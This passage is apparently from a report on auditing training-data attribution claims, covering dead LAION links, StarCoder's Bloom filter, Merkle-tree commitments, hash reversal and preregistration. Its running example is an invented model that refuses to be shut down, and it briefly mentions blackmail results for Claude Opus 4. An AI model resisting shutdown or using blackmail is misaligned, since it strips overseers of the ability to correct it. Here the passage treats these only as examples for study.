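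Anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the images from the websites that host them. Two developers who start from the same list of addresses can therefore end up with different training corpora. If a researcher claims that a particular LAION record influenced an image generator, whoever controls the website at the time a reader checks determines what the reader finds at that address.

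The same image can also appear under more than one address. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicates, or about 12 per cent of the list. Deleting one record of a duplicated image and retraining might change nothing, because the image remains under another address.

### Dead links and changed images

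Several groups have measured how fast such lists decay. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10 per cent of LAION-5B's links were dead about a year after its release. When Hong and colleagues downloaded part of CommonPool, a similar list of 12.8 billion images from 2023, 21.4 per cent of the links failed. Web pages disappear too. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38 per cent of pages from 2013 inaccessible a decade later. The archive estimates that its own copies preserve only about 15 per cent of otherwise dead pages.

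A working link may be more dangerous than a dead one, because the content behind it can change without warning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared the original images from Conceptual Captions, a 2018 list of 3.3 million addresses, with a fresh download in 2023. About 2.9 million addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million returned exactly the same file.

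| List | Time of check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B images (2022) | 2023 | About 10% of links dead |
| CommonPool images (2023) | April 2025 | 21.4% of links failed |
| Conceptual Captions images (2018) | 2023 | 12% gone, 55% changed, 33% identical |
| LAION-400M images (2021) | August 2022 | 45% changed |
| Web pages from 2013 | About 2023 | 38% gone |

A failed download does not prove that an image is gone. Websites that refused access caused 19 per cent of CommonPool's failures, and some of those images may still open in an ordinary browser. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a check of 600 web addresses that had returned ambiguous errors. Only 11 per cent were dead, and most of the others belonged to working sites that had put up a paywall or blocked automated visitors.

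The figures for changed images include many harmless changes. A website that compresses or slightly shrinks its pictures produces new files that look the same to a person. The LAION-400M figure comes from a looser test, which compares numerical summaries of the images and counts any similarity below 0.99 as a change. By that test, 175 million of the 408 million images had changed by April 2022, five months after the original release, but only 8 million more had changed by August. Websites probably did not alter their pictures so quickly and then almost stop, so part of the April figure may reflect differences in how LAION and Carlini and colleagues downloaded and processed the images.

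Some changes replace one picture with another. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and decide what every old address on it returns. Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71 per cent of LAION-400M's images, about 2.9 million, were on expired domains. They found no sign that anyone had used this to tamper with a training set, though the new owner of one domain was returning an advertisement in place of every image.

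### Why an address needs a date and a hash

Suppose a developer names a news photograph as the main influence on a generated picture and gives its web address, but a reader who follows the address finds a photograph of someone else. The developer may have made a mistake, or the newspaper may have changed the picture, and the reader cannot tell which from the address alone.

To find the right version of an image in a web archive, a reader needs the date on which the developer downloaded it for training. For a model trained on LAION-5B, that date may be years after Common Crawl saved the page with the caption, and months after LAION fetched the image to check it.

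A content hash lets the reader confirm that a copy from an archive or anywhere else is the same file. At Carlini and colleagues' suggestion, LAION has since released hashes of the image files for four of its lists. But a hash identifies only the version it was computed from. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody kept the original files for LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably describe a later download, and a match would not show that the image was the one LAION originally listed. Developers can avoid this problem by computing the hashes when they collect the data.

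Exact hashes would also reject 1.8 million of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online, including many that look unchanged. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image is resized or compressed, would accept more of them, but someone can deliberately make a different image that passes. An attribution study could publish both hashes. An exact match would give certainty, and a perceptual match alone would give weaker evidence.

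### When an identifier leads to private or unlawful material

Because LAION published its list, outsiders could inspect it. In December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the dataset down. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version with about 5.5 billion records that omitted links to the detected material. Outsiders could not have inspected a private corpus this way. But until the takedown the list could also have led people to the material, and LAION could not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

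Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, or 12.8 million records, and found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children. They estimate that the full list links to at least 136,000 résumés of people whom they could also find elsewhere online. CommonPool's creators had run software to detect faces for blurring, but it missed an estimated 100 million or more. They stored the position of each detected face in the list and left the blurring to the download program, so anyone could switch off the blurring or use the positions to collect the faces.

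A developer that publishes addresses avoids copying other people's work, but it is still responsible for what the addresses lead to. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images". That was true, but a searchable list makes it much easier to find a document that hardly anyone would have come across otherwise. An identifier can also expose information that a developer has removed. Cohere removed a username and a date from a web page before publishing it, and a link to the original would have revealed both.

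Live addresses have one advantage for privacy. If someone persuades a website to remove a photograph, the address stops working for everyone who has the list. A pointer to an archived copy is much more useful for checking a claim because it still works after the website has removed the page, but for the same reason it leaves the person the document is about with less control.

An attribution study can check its documents for private material more thoroughly than LAION could, because it needs to identify far fewer of them. LAION's 5.8 billion images are too many for people to look through, but a developer that publishes the top ten documents for 100 queries has at most 1,000 to check. Its staff could open each one and, if it contained a private person's medical history or an identity document, publish the score and a short description instead of the identifier. Hong and colleagues took similar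 care with their evidence. They reworded captions, changed identifying details, made sure that searching for the new wording did not bring up the original, and kept the identifiers on a secure server.

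## StarCoder's membership filter: content hashes and commitments

Content hashes can provide some of the evidence of membership that web addresses do not. The best-known example comes from StarCoder, a code-writing model released in 2023 by BigCode, an open research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. With the model, BigCode offered an online tool, built on a 26-gigabyte file, that tests whether a piece of code was in the training data.

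### What a hash does

Developers compute content hashes with a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), and changing one character of the input changes them beyond recognition:

| Input | First 16 digits of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

SHA-256 gives the same output for the same input on every computer. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The only known way to recover an unknown input from its hash is to guess inputs and hash each guess.

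The simplest disclosure would be a list with one hash per training document, which would take up about 12 gigabytes for the 365 million passages of C4. But a reader whose copy of a document had one extra space at the end would find no match. A novelist who tested a single chapter would also find no match if the developer had hashed the whole book.

### How the filter works

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) called on developers to publish compact records of their training data that anyone can query. For their own record, they cut each document into 50-character pieces. StarCoder's roughly 800 gigabytes of code would yield about 16 billion pieces, and a list of their SHA-256 hashes would fill more than 500 gigabytes. A Bloom filter needs only about 14 bits per piece because it tolerates a small error rate.

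The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To insert a document, the developer:

1. standardises the whitespace, so that indentation makes no difference
2. cuts the text into consecutive pieces of 50 characters that do not overlap
3. applies several hash functions to each piece, each of which gives a position in the row
4. sets the bits at those positions to 1.

To look up a text, a reader:

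1. standardises the whitespace in the same way
2. takes every run of 50 characters, starting from the first character, then the second, and so on
3. applies the same hash functions to each run and looks at the bits in those positions.

If any of a run's bits is 0, the developer never inserted that run. If all of them are 1, the developer probably did. Suppose a filter has 16 bits and three hash functions. The developer inserts one run, which sets bits 3, 8 and 14, and another, which sets bits 1, 8 and 10. A reader then tests a run that hashes to positions 1, 5 and 14. Bit 5 is still 0, so the run is certainly absent. Another run hashes to positions 1, 3 and 10. All three bits are 1, but they were set by two different runs, so this match is a false positive.

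The reader has to test every starting point because the developer's cuts could fall anywhere in the text. Any text of 99 characters or more must contain at least one complete piece. A shorter text can straddle a cut and go undetected even though it was in the corpus.

The rate of false positives depends on the number of bits, m, the number of inserted pieces, n, and the number of hash functions, k. Inserting the pieces sets a bit kn times, so the probability that a particular bit is still 0 at the end is about e^(−kn/m). A false positive requires k bits that all happen to be 1, which has a probability of

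(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per piece and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so the false-positive rate is 0.503^7, or about 0.8 per cent. With 14.4 bits and 10 functions, it falls to 0.1 per cent, the rate Marone and Van Durme aimed for. They measured 0.07 per cent on newspaper articles written after their corpus was collected.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a 1,000-character function, which contains 951 runs of 50 characters, will have about one chance match on average. Marone and Van Durme therefore look for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart, as a genuine copy would produce. The chance that an unrelated 1,000-character text contains a chain of three is less than one in a million. Someone who knows how the filter works could still fake a chain by rearranging genuine pieces, because the filter does not record their order.

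### StarCoder's filter in use

In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) applied this design to their training files. The filter is about 3 per cent the size of the data. According to Marone and Van Durme, it runs on one rented machine with 32 gigabytes of memory and answers most queries in tens of milliseconds. An extension for a popular code editor uses it to highlight any part of the model's output that matches the training data. Users can then search a full index of the corpus to find the source file and its repository.

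Li and colleagues warn that neither tool distinguishes standard code, which thousands of programmers have written, from code that belongs to someone in particular, so a match does not necessarily mean that the model copied from anyone.

For StarCoder, the filter is mainly a convenience. The corpus is public, so a sceptic can rebuild the filter and compare it with the published one. BigCode also had less reason than most developers to worry about copyright claims, because it had tried to include only code with permissive licences and had let programmers opt out. Marone and Van Durme point out that a company with a private corpus could release a filter too. Such a filter would contain no readable text but would let every author and publisher check for their own work.

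In the invented shutdown example from the first section, a reader with the full short story could use such a filter to find where the developer had cut its copy, because the matches would stop there. But nobody outside the company has the sample dialogues that influenced the model most, and outsiders cannot test for a document they have never seen. The filter therefore helps little with the completeness check.

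It also would not prove that the developer trained on what it put in the filter. The developer could add a hundred science-fiction stories to the filter after deciding to blame science fiction, or could leave out embarrassing material. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), which describes an earlier filter for stopping a model from repeating its training text, notes that a developer can build one in parallel with a pass through the training data. This would prevent accidental mismatches between the filter and the training data, but not deliberate ones.

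The filter allows a rough check on how many pieces were inserted. With 10 hash functions and 14.4 bits per piece, half the bits should be 1. If the developer had inserted only half of the claimed corpus, about 29 per cent of the bits would be 1. A dishonest developer could hide the shortfall by inserting random strings.

Membership also says nothing about influence. All ten documents in the shutdown example would match, including the soup recipe.

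### What later tools have added

BigCode's next release extended both the filter and the identifiers. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe a filter of about 70 gigabytes that also covers documentation, textbooks and papers. They also published an identifier for each source-code file in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public code. The identifier contains a hash of the file and a label for its type (*The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem*, 2023). Unlike a web address, whose contents can change, it lets readers both retrieve a file from the archive and confirm that they have the right one. The format became an international standard in 2025, according to the references in *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026).

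Outside researchers have used the newer filter to study how training data affects model behaviour. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16,899 small bugs from Java projects, and the correction for each, were in the training data. They found neither version for 67 per cent of the pairs. The models they tested reproduced faulty lines far more often than corrected ones, and the difference was greater when only the faulty version had matched the filter.

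This is suggestive, but it does not test causation, because a mistake that appears in the data may be a common one that a model would make without that example. The matches are also less certain than they seem. Al-Kaswan and colleagues lengthened short snippets to 99 characters by adding the surrounding code, so each test covers 50 runs. If a single matching run counts as presence, about 5 per cent of absent snippets will pass by chance. A match can also consist mostly of the surrounding code, which is the same for the bug and its correction.

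The filter probably covers the cleaned training data rather than the full dataset. Al-Kaswan and colleagues put the filter's size at 90 gigabytes and compare this with the full dataset's 68 terabytes. At 14.4 bits per 50-character piece, a 90-gigabyte filter can cover only about 2.5 terabytes of text, which is close to the roughly 3 terabytes that Lozhkov and colleagues kept for training after cleaning. A snippet that fails the test could therefore still be in the full dataset.

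Other tools allow more flexible searches but need the text itself. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest synonyms and related terms, then looks for these in a 22.4-terabyte index of 4.6 trillion tokens. With the added terms, searches of a smaller test collection could reach 85.0 per cent of the relevant documents, up from 69.6 per cent. Marone and Van Durme warn that users of such a service could extract whole documents by repeatedly extending their queries, which makes it unsuitable for a private corpus.

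### What exact matching misses

As with LAION's images, texts that look identical can have different hashes. For example, Windows and Unix mark the end of a line with different characters. Standardising whitespace removes that difference, but not the difference between curly and straight quotation marks, or between two developers' copies of a web page from which they removed different menus.

Hashing tokens instead of characters also requires the reader to use the developer's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Even with the same tokeniser, details such as capitalisation can change how text is split, so "This is a string" and "THIS Is A stRing" may have no tokens in common.

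Near-duplicates are the most serious problem for an attribution claim. If a programmer changes 20 characters of a 1,000-character function, one in every 50, no run of 50 characters stays intact. The filter would find no match, although a model could learn much the same thing from either version.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences, and the researchers found near-duplicates still in the data for each one they looked up. When they instead deleted every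 passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new models could complete about 1 per cent, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

They also showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the gap. They took new texts, such as a recent blog post, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce a text exactly from copies in which about half the tokens had been replaced with random ones. Almost none of this material would match a filter of 50-character strings. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a text played no part in training.

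One remedy is to compare many small fingerprints instead of a few long strings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes winnowing, a method teachers use to catch copied programming homework. It removes comments and whitespace, hashes every run of five characters, and keeps the smallest hash in each group of four neighbouring hashes. Two programs that share most of their fingerprints are probably related, and renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints near that name. But anyone can try every combination of five characters, so publishing these fingerprints would reveal much more about a private corpus than publishing hashes of long strings.

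### Commitments and Merkle trees

A developer that does not want the public to test its corpus can still publish a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding (the published value reveals nothing about the secret) and binding (the developer cannot later claim that the secret was something else).

To commit to a document, the developer picks a long random number (a salt), hashes it together with the document, and publishes the hash. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals the salt and the document, and anyone can hash them again to check that the result matches the published hash.

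Publishing billions of separate commitments would be clumsy. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual solution, a Merkle tree, which combines them into a single value. For four documents, d₁ to d₄, with salts r₁ to r₄ and a hash function H, the developer calculates:

- h₁ = H(r₁, d₁), h₂ = H(r₂, d₂), h₃ = H(r₃, d₃) and h₄ = H(r₄, d₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

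The developer publishes only the root. To show that the third document was in the set, it reveals d₃, r₃, h₄ and h₁₂. A reader calculates h₃ from the document and its salt, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. If the developer had changed a single letter of d₃ since publishing, h₃, h₃₄ and the root would all be different. The reader learns nothing about the text of the other three documents.

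Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to the proof. For 5 million documents, the developer supplies 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The developer can also hash other facts together with each document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes the source, the licence and a hash that records how the developer processed the text.

The date of the commitment matters as much as its content. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests publishing the root in an append-only log. If Anthropic had done this when it assembled the corpus for Claude Opus 4, it could later have revealed a few stories about hostile AI and shown that it had not added them after the blackmail results. Readers would still have to trust that Anthropic trained the model on the committed corpus. Checking that requires evidence about the training run, such as the record of training steps that *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes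 to spot-check.

### Opening scores at random

A developer can commit to influence scores in the same way and let an auditor test a sample:

1. The developer scores every document for a query and builds a Merkle tree in which each entry contains a salt, a document and its score.
2. It publishes the root and the number of entries.
3. The auditor then picks entries at random.
4. The developer opens them, and the auditor checks each one against the root and recalculates its score.

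The developer must publish the root before the auditor chooses which documents to check. Otherwise the developer could score those documents honestly and make up the other scores. An entry that the developer refuses to open should count as false.

If a share p of the entries is false, the probability that s random openings miss all of them is (1 − p)^s. The auditor therefore needs this many openings to find at least one:

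| Share of false entries | Openings for a 95% chance | Openings for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of openings an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the corpus. In a study like Cohere's, with documents of 512 tokens, 299 openings would show the auditor about 153,000 of the 2.5 billion tokens. The auditor would also need the model and the fitted Hessian approximation, but could work under a confidentiality agreement, so the text would not have to become public.

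Random openings are good at detecting widespread fabrication, such as the billion invented scores described in the section on Cohere, but they can easily miss a few well-chosen false scores. If a developer falsified ten scores out of 5 million, enough to replace an entire top ten, 299 openings would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 1.3 million openings, a quarter of the list.

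The auditor should therefore open every document near the top and sample only the rest. In the shutdown example, this would expose the film review whose score a software error had inflated. It would probably miss a false score of zero for the developer's own sample dialogues, because millions of other documents have genuine low scores. The auditor could look for those dialogues by searching the committed texts on the developer's premises for words such as "shutdown" and rescoring the matches. Opening documents could not reveal the dialogues if the developer had left them out of the tree.

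### The New York taxi records

A hash protects a text only if nobody can guess the text. In 2014, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of more than 173 million trips in response to a freedom-of-information request. The records gave the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. They had hashes from an older function, MD5, in place of the driver's licence number and the taxi's medallion number.

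Pandurangan, a software engineer, read an online comment that one driver seemed to be making an extraordinary number of trips. FlowingData's *lessons from improperly anonymized taxi logs* (2014) quotes the explanation that the driver's code was the MD5 hash of the single character "0", which pointed to a data collection error. The match also showed that the commission had hashed the numbers without adding anything secret.

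The numbers follow fixed formats, so only about 24 million are possible. Pandurangan hashed them all in less than two minutes and matched the results to the codes in the records. Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014) reports that the whole job took less than two hours. Since public lists connected licence numbers to names, anyone could work out where a particular driver had been. The weakness was the small number of possible inputs, which a newer hash function would not have fixed.

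StatsChat's *Slightly too Open Data* (2014) explains that a hash protects an input an attacker knows nothing about, but fails when the attacker knows a lot about the input and lacks only a detail. Many training documents contain text like this. Suppose a form has standard wording and one unknown nine-digit identity number. Hashing all billion possibilities would take about 83 minutes at the speed of Pandurangan's 2014 calculation, and much less today.

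A Bloom filter gives somewhat better protection than a list of full hashes because its false positives hide the right answer. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a billion guesses would produce about a million false matches along with the true one. But if the attacker has only two guesses, such as a named patient's positive or negative test result, a match is fairly reliable. Cutting the text into non-overlapping pieces also helps. If the developer inserted every overlapping run, an attacker who had one run could recover the whole document one character at a time by trying each possibility. With non-overlapping pieces, the attacker must guess the next 50 characters at once.

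The model could supply those guesses. If it produces what looks like a real person's address and medical history, the filter can help confirm that the text comes from the training data and isn't made up.

Secret salts prevent all of this guessing. A salt of 256 random bits has about 10^77 possible values, so even someone who knows every word of a document cannot calculate its hash without the salt. The salt must stay secret because anyone who sees it can try guesses one by one. Websites often store a salt next to each hashed password, which stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for every site but doesn't stop them from guessing each password separately. If New York had hashed each taxi number with the same secret salt, researchers could have followed a taxi from trip to trip without learning its number, though someone who had seen a passenger get in at a known time and place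 might still have identified the taxi.

Salts also prevent the public from testing membership, because even a novelist with the exact text of her book cannot calculate its salted hash without the salt. A developer could use an open filter for long texts already on the public web and salted commitments for everything else. It would have to screen the public texts first, since a web page can contain a phone number or a diagnosis. A later section discusses whether hashes of such details still legally count as personal data.

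For salted documents, the developer could answer individual requests. The novelist would submit her book, and if it was in the corpus, the developer would send her the salt and the hashes that connect it to the published root, so she could confirm the answer herself. If the developer said the book was not in the corpus, she would have to take its word, because a Merkle tree of separately salted documents cannot prove that a document is missing.

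## Registered reports: fixing queries, methods and code in advance

A developer that has committed to its corpus can no longer change the documents, but it can still choose which analysis to publish. It can try several queries, models, attribution methods and cut-offs, then show readers the combination that best supports its claim.

Suppose that 9 per cent of a corpus is science fiction, and that an attribution method is so poor that its top ten documents are in effect a random sample. At least three of the ten will be science fiction about 5 per cent of the time. If the developer tries 20 unrelated queries, the chance that at least one of them produces such a list is

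1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Readers who see only that list may well take it for evidence. If they knew about all 20 attempts, they could require a stronger result, such as five or more science-fiction documents in one list. A random list contains that many only about once in 1,000 queries, so 20 attempts would produce one about 2 per cent of the time.

Two wordings of a question tend to retrieve some of the same documents, so real attempts are seldom unrelated, and the true figure is lower than 64 per cent. An honest researcher who drops a query because its results look noisy, and then tries another, makes the same kind of selection without noticing. Preregistering the plan is meant to prevent this.

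### Evidence from psychology and medicine

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" both for plans that reviewers have approved and plans that nobody has reviewed. A registered report is the stricter kind. Before the results exist, the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports are less affected by journals' preference for positive results, by false positives, or by both.

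The comparison cannot establish this, because authors chose their format. They may have used registered reports for hypotheses they thought unlikely and for repeats of doubtful experiments, which would fail more often in any format. Still, the ordinary papers' 96 per cent success rate is suspicious in itself. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would have succeeded only 80 per cent of the time.

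Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a similar contrast in medicine. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 per cent) did. Investigators had publicly registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

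Registration was introduced around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin make some rival explanations less likely. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so the later drugs were not being compared with stronger treatments. But effective new heart drugs may have been getting harder to find, and journals were tightening other reporting rules at the same time. Many of the trials were also registered late. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, some as early as 1991.

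Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. This does not prove that earlier investigators switched outcomes, but it suggests how much they could have gained by doing so.

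### Preregistration in machine learning

There is much less evidence about machine learning. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for preregistration in research on language processing and includes draft questions for a registration form. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. The first led to a volume of proceedings, but nobody seems to have compared the workshops' papers with ordinary ones, as Scheel and colleagues did for psychology.

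In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) give an example of the freedom researchers have in reporting results. With the same data and model specification, researchers could report nearly 100 per cent accuracy at predicting whether a social-media post would be shared at least ten times, or report that they could explain only about 35 per cent of the variation in how often people share posts. The first result sounds impressive mainly because very few posts reach ten shares.

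Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two stages. Before training a model, researchers record their question, data, measures of success and baselines. Before opening the test data, they record the final model, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. Six doctoral students tried this in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Five saw clear value in it, and one kept to the registered method for filling in missing values despite coming to prefer another. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had to remind several students to commit to their choices, so it provides little evidence about the effect on published results.

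No preregistered study of influence scores appears to have been published. The closest is an experiment that measured influence directly. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, eight in each of four groups. Early in training, three of the groups had one row of a 256-row batch replaced with text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real person for one group, an invented person for another, and random characters for the third. The fourth group trained on the original row. Fifty steps later, models trained on one of the two passages about a person predicted that passage slightly better than models trained on the other. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage.

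Speck and Shepard registered a single comparison, which tested whether the two passages about people, one real and one invented, would shift the finished model by different amounts. They measured the shift by how much the loss rises along a straight line between the model's parameters and those of an otherwise identical model, and they found no detectable difference. Because the plan is public, readers can see that they later changed their interpretation of the test, which they also disclosed. They had registered it as a test of whether true and false passages have different effects, but after seeing the result they described it as a test of whether it matters that the person appears elsewhere in the corpus. The real person appears there four times and the invented one never, so the design cannot separate the effect of truth from the effect of appearing elsewhere.

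### How much the choice of method matters

The choice of attribution method alone gives a developer considerable freedom over the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 training documents for each. The methods relied on four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning, here from separate models) and shared words. Gradient-based rankings of the documents had almost no correlation with embedding-based rankings.

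The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word overlap paired with embeddings. These figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits a separate prediction rule for each query and allows a higher score from one method to predict a lower rank from the other. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore score 100 per cent.

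Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could use results like theirs to choose a method that supports a desired claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. When methods barely agree, trying several of them helps a developer do this almost as much as trying unrelated queries, because each method gives a nearly independent chance of a favourable list.

Attribution methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence accurately. The ranking of training examples still depended on how they defined influence. Rankings differed between removing an example and increasing its weight, and between measuring the effect on the model's loss and measuring it on the model's raw score for an answer. The effects of one extra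 training step were almost uncorrelated with those calculated by the classical influence function. A developer that dislikes one ranking can therefore get another by slightly changing the definition.

No method is best for every purpose, so a developer could defend choosing almost any of them. In controlled tests, Sindlinger and colleagues measured how many of the top ten sentences contained the grammatical pattern in the query. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the influence methods scored at most 30 per cent, while the word search BM25 scored 100 per cent. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best influence method scored 86 per cent and beat BM25. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the best influence method for all four grammatical patterns they tested, and TrackStar was the best for facts.

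*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) shows that the same freedom extends to causal checks. It tests attribution methods on tabular-data models trained on synthetic tasks by removing the tasks each method ranks highest. Removing the 10 per cent of tasks ranked highest by influence functions reduced performance by 0.008 more than removing tasks at random, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two other gradient methods, the difference was only 0.002 and 0.001. For a method based on similarity between internal states, removal reduced performance by 0.005 less than random removal did.

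For influence functions, the paper also reports that removing 5 per cent of the tasks gave a clearer result, and the researchers treat this as the cleaner test of the ranking. They may be right, but readers cannot know whether they would have preferred 10 per cent if that had given the clearer result. With a registered report, the percentage would have been fixed in advance.

### What to register for a private corpus

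A developer can register an attribution study without revealing any of its training documents. For the invented shutdown example from the first section, the registration might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Science fiction is the main source of the model's refusals to be shut down |
| Queries | 20 prompts, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 ways to announce a shutdown, each with the model's first refusal |
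| Model | The final pretrained checkpoint, with a hash of its parameters |
| Corpus sample | 5 million documents from the committed corpus, drawn with a random number published after registration |
| Method | EK-FAC in a named version of a public library, with the complete settings |
| Exclusions | None |
| Cut-off | The 50 highest-scoring documents for each query |
| Labelling | Two readers classify these documents, mixed with random ones, without knowing the scores |
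| Result against the claim | Science fiction is less than twice as common in the top 50s as in the sample, or another kind of text is more over-represented |

The last row matters most because, without it, the developer could interpret almost any list as support. If the top documents were about hospices and factory closures, for example, the developer might decide that its real claim had been about endings in general.

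The entry for the model must name one checkpoint because scores can change completely between models, as they did when Cohere's two models gave almost uncorrelated scores to the same documents. The entry for exclusions would have helped readers of Anthropic's 2023 study, who cannot tell whether the researchers chose the threshold for dropping passages before or after seeing which ones it would remove.

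The method entry should name the method and state which optimizer it assumes. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through each later training step in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* These methods usually assume simple gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, a more complicated optimizer. When the researchers accounted for AdamW in one GPT-2 experiment, the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84. The entry should also include the three choices that Li and colleagues varied: which behaviour the score measures, how the method changes the data, and how the model is supposed to respond.

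If the developer plans a causal check, it should also register how many documents it will remove, how many random removals it will compare them with, and how large an effect it predicts. Such checks take a lot of compute even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to test its attributions for grammatical patterns. A developer without enough compute to retrain its main model could register a test on a smaller one.

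Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, but they should explain each change and still report the original analysis. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes one such decision. The researchers had expected to exclude legal questions from their main analysis because an earlier version of their method had discarded most of the answers in that domain. They kept the questions, partly because the method now discarded far fewer answers and partly because excluding them would have removed one of five registered tests just before they read the result.

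*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, lists every registered prediction and marks it as passed, failed or impossible to score. A similar list in an attribution study would make missing queries obvious.

### What code adds

Code can specify every detail of a calculation, which a written plan cannot do. Bergson, for example, reads its instructions from a short text file that names the model, dataset, queries and processing steps, and it saves each step's output by default. A developer could register this file after replacing the address of the private corpus with the published root of its commitment. Another laboratory could then run the same steps on Olmo 3 and its public data.

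Developers also now have less reason to rely on confidential code. The public code that Cohere used for comparison in 2024 handled models of up to about 1 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library that ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four Nvidia H200 chips. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It can also record gradients during an ordinary training run, without changes to the training code, and store them for later queries.

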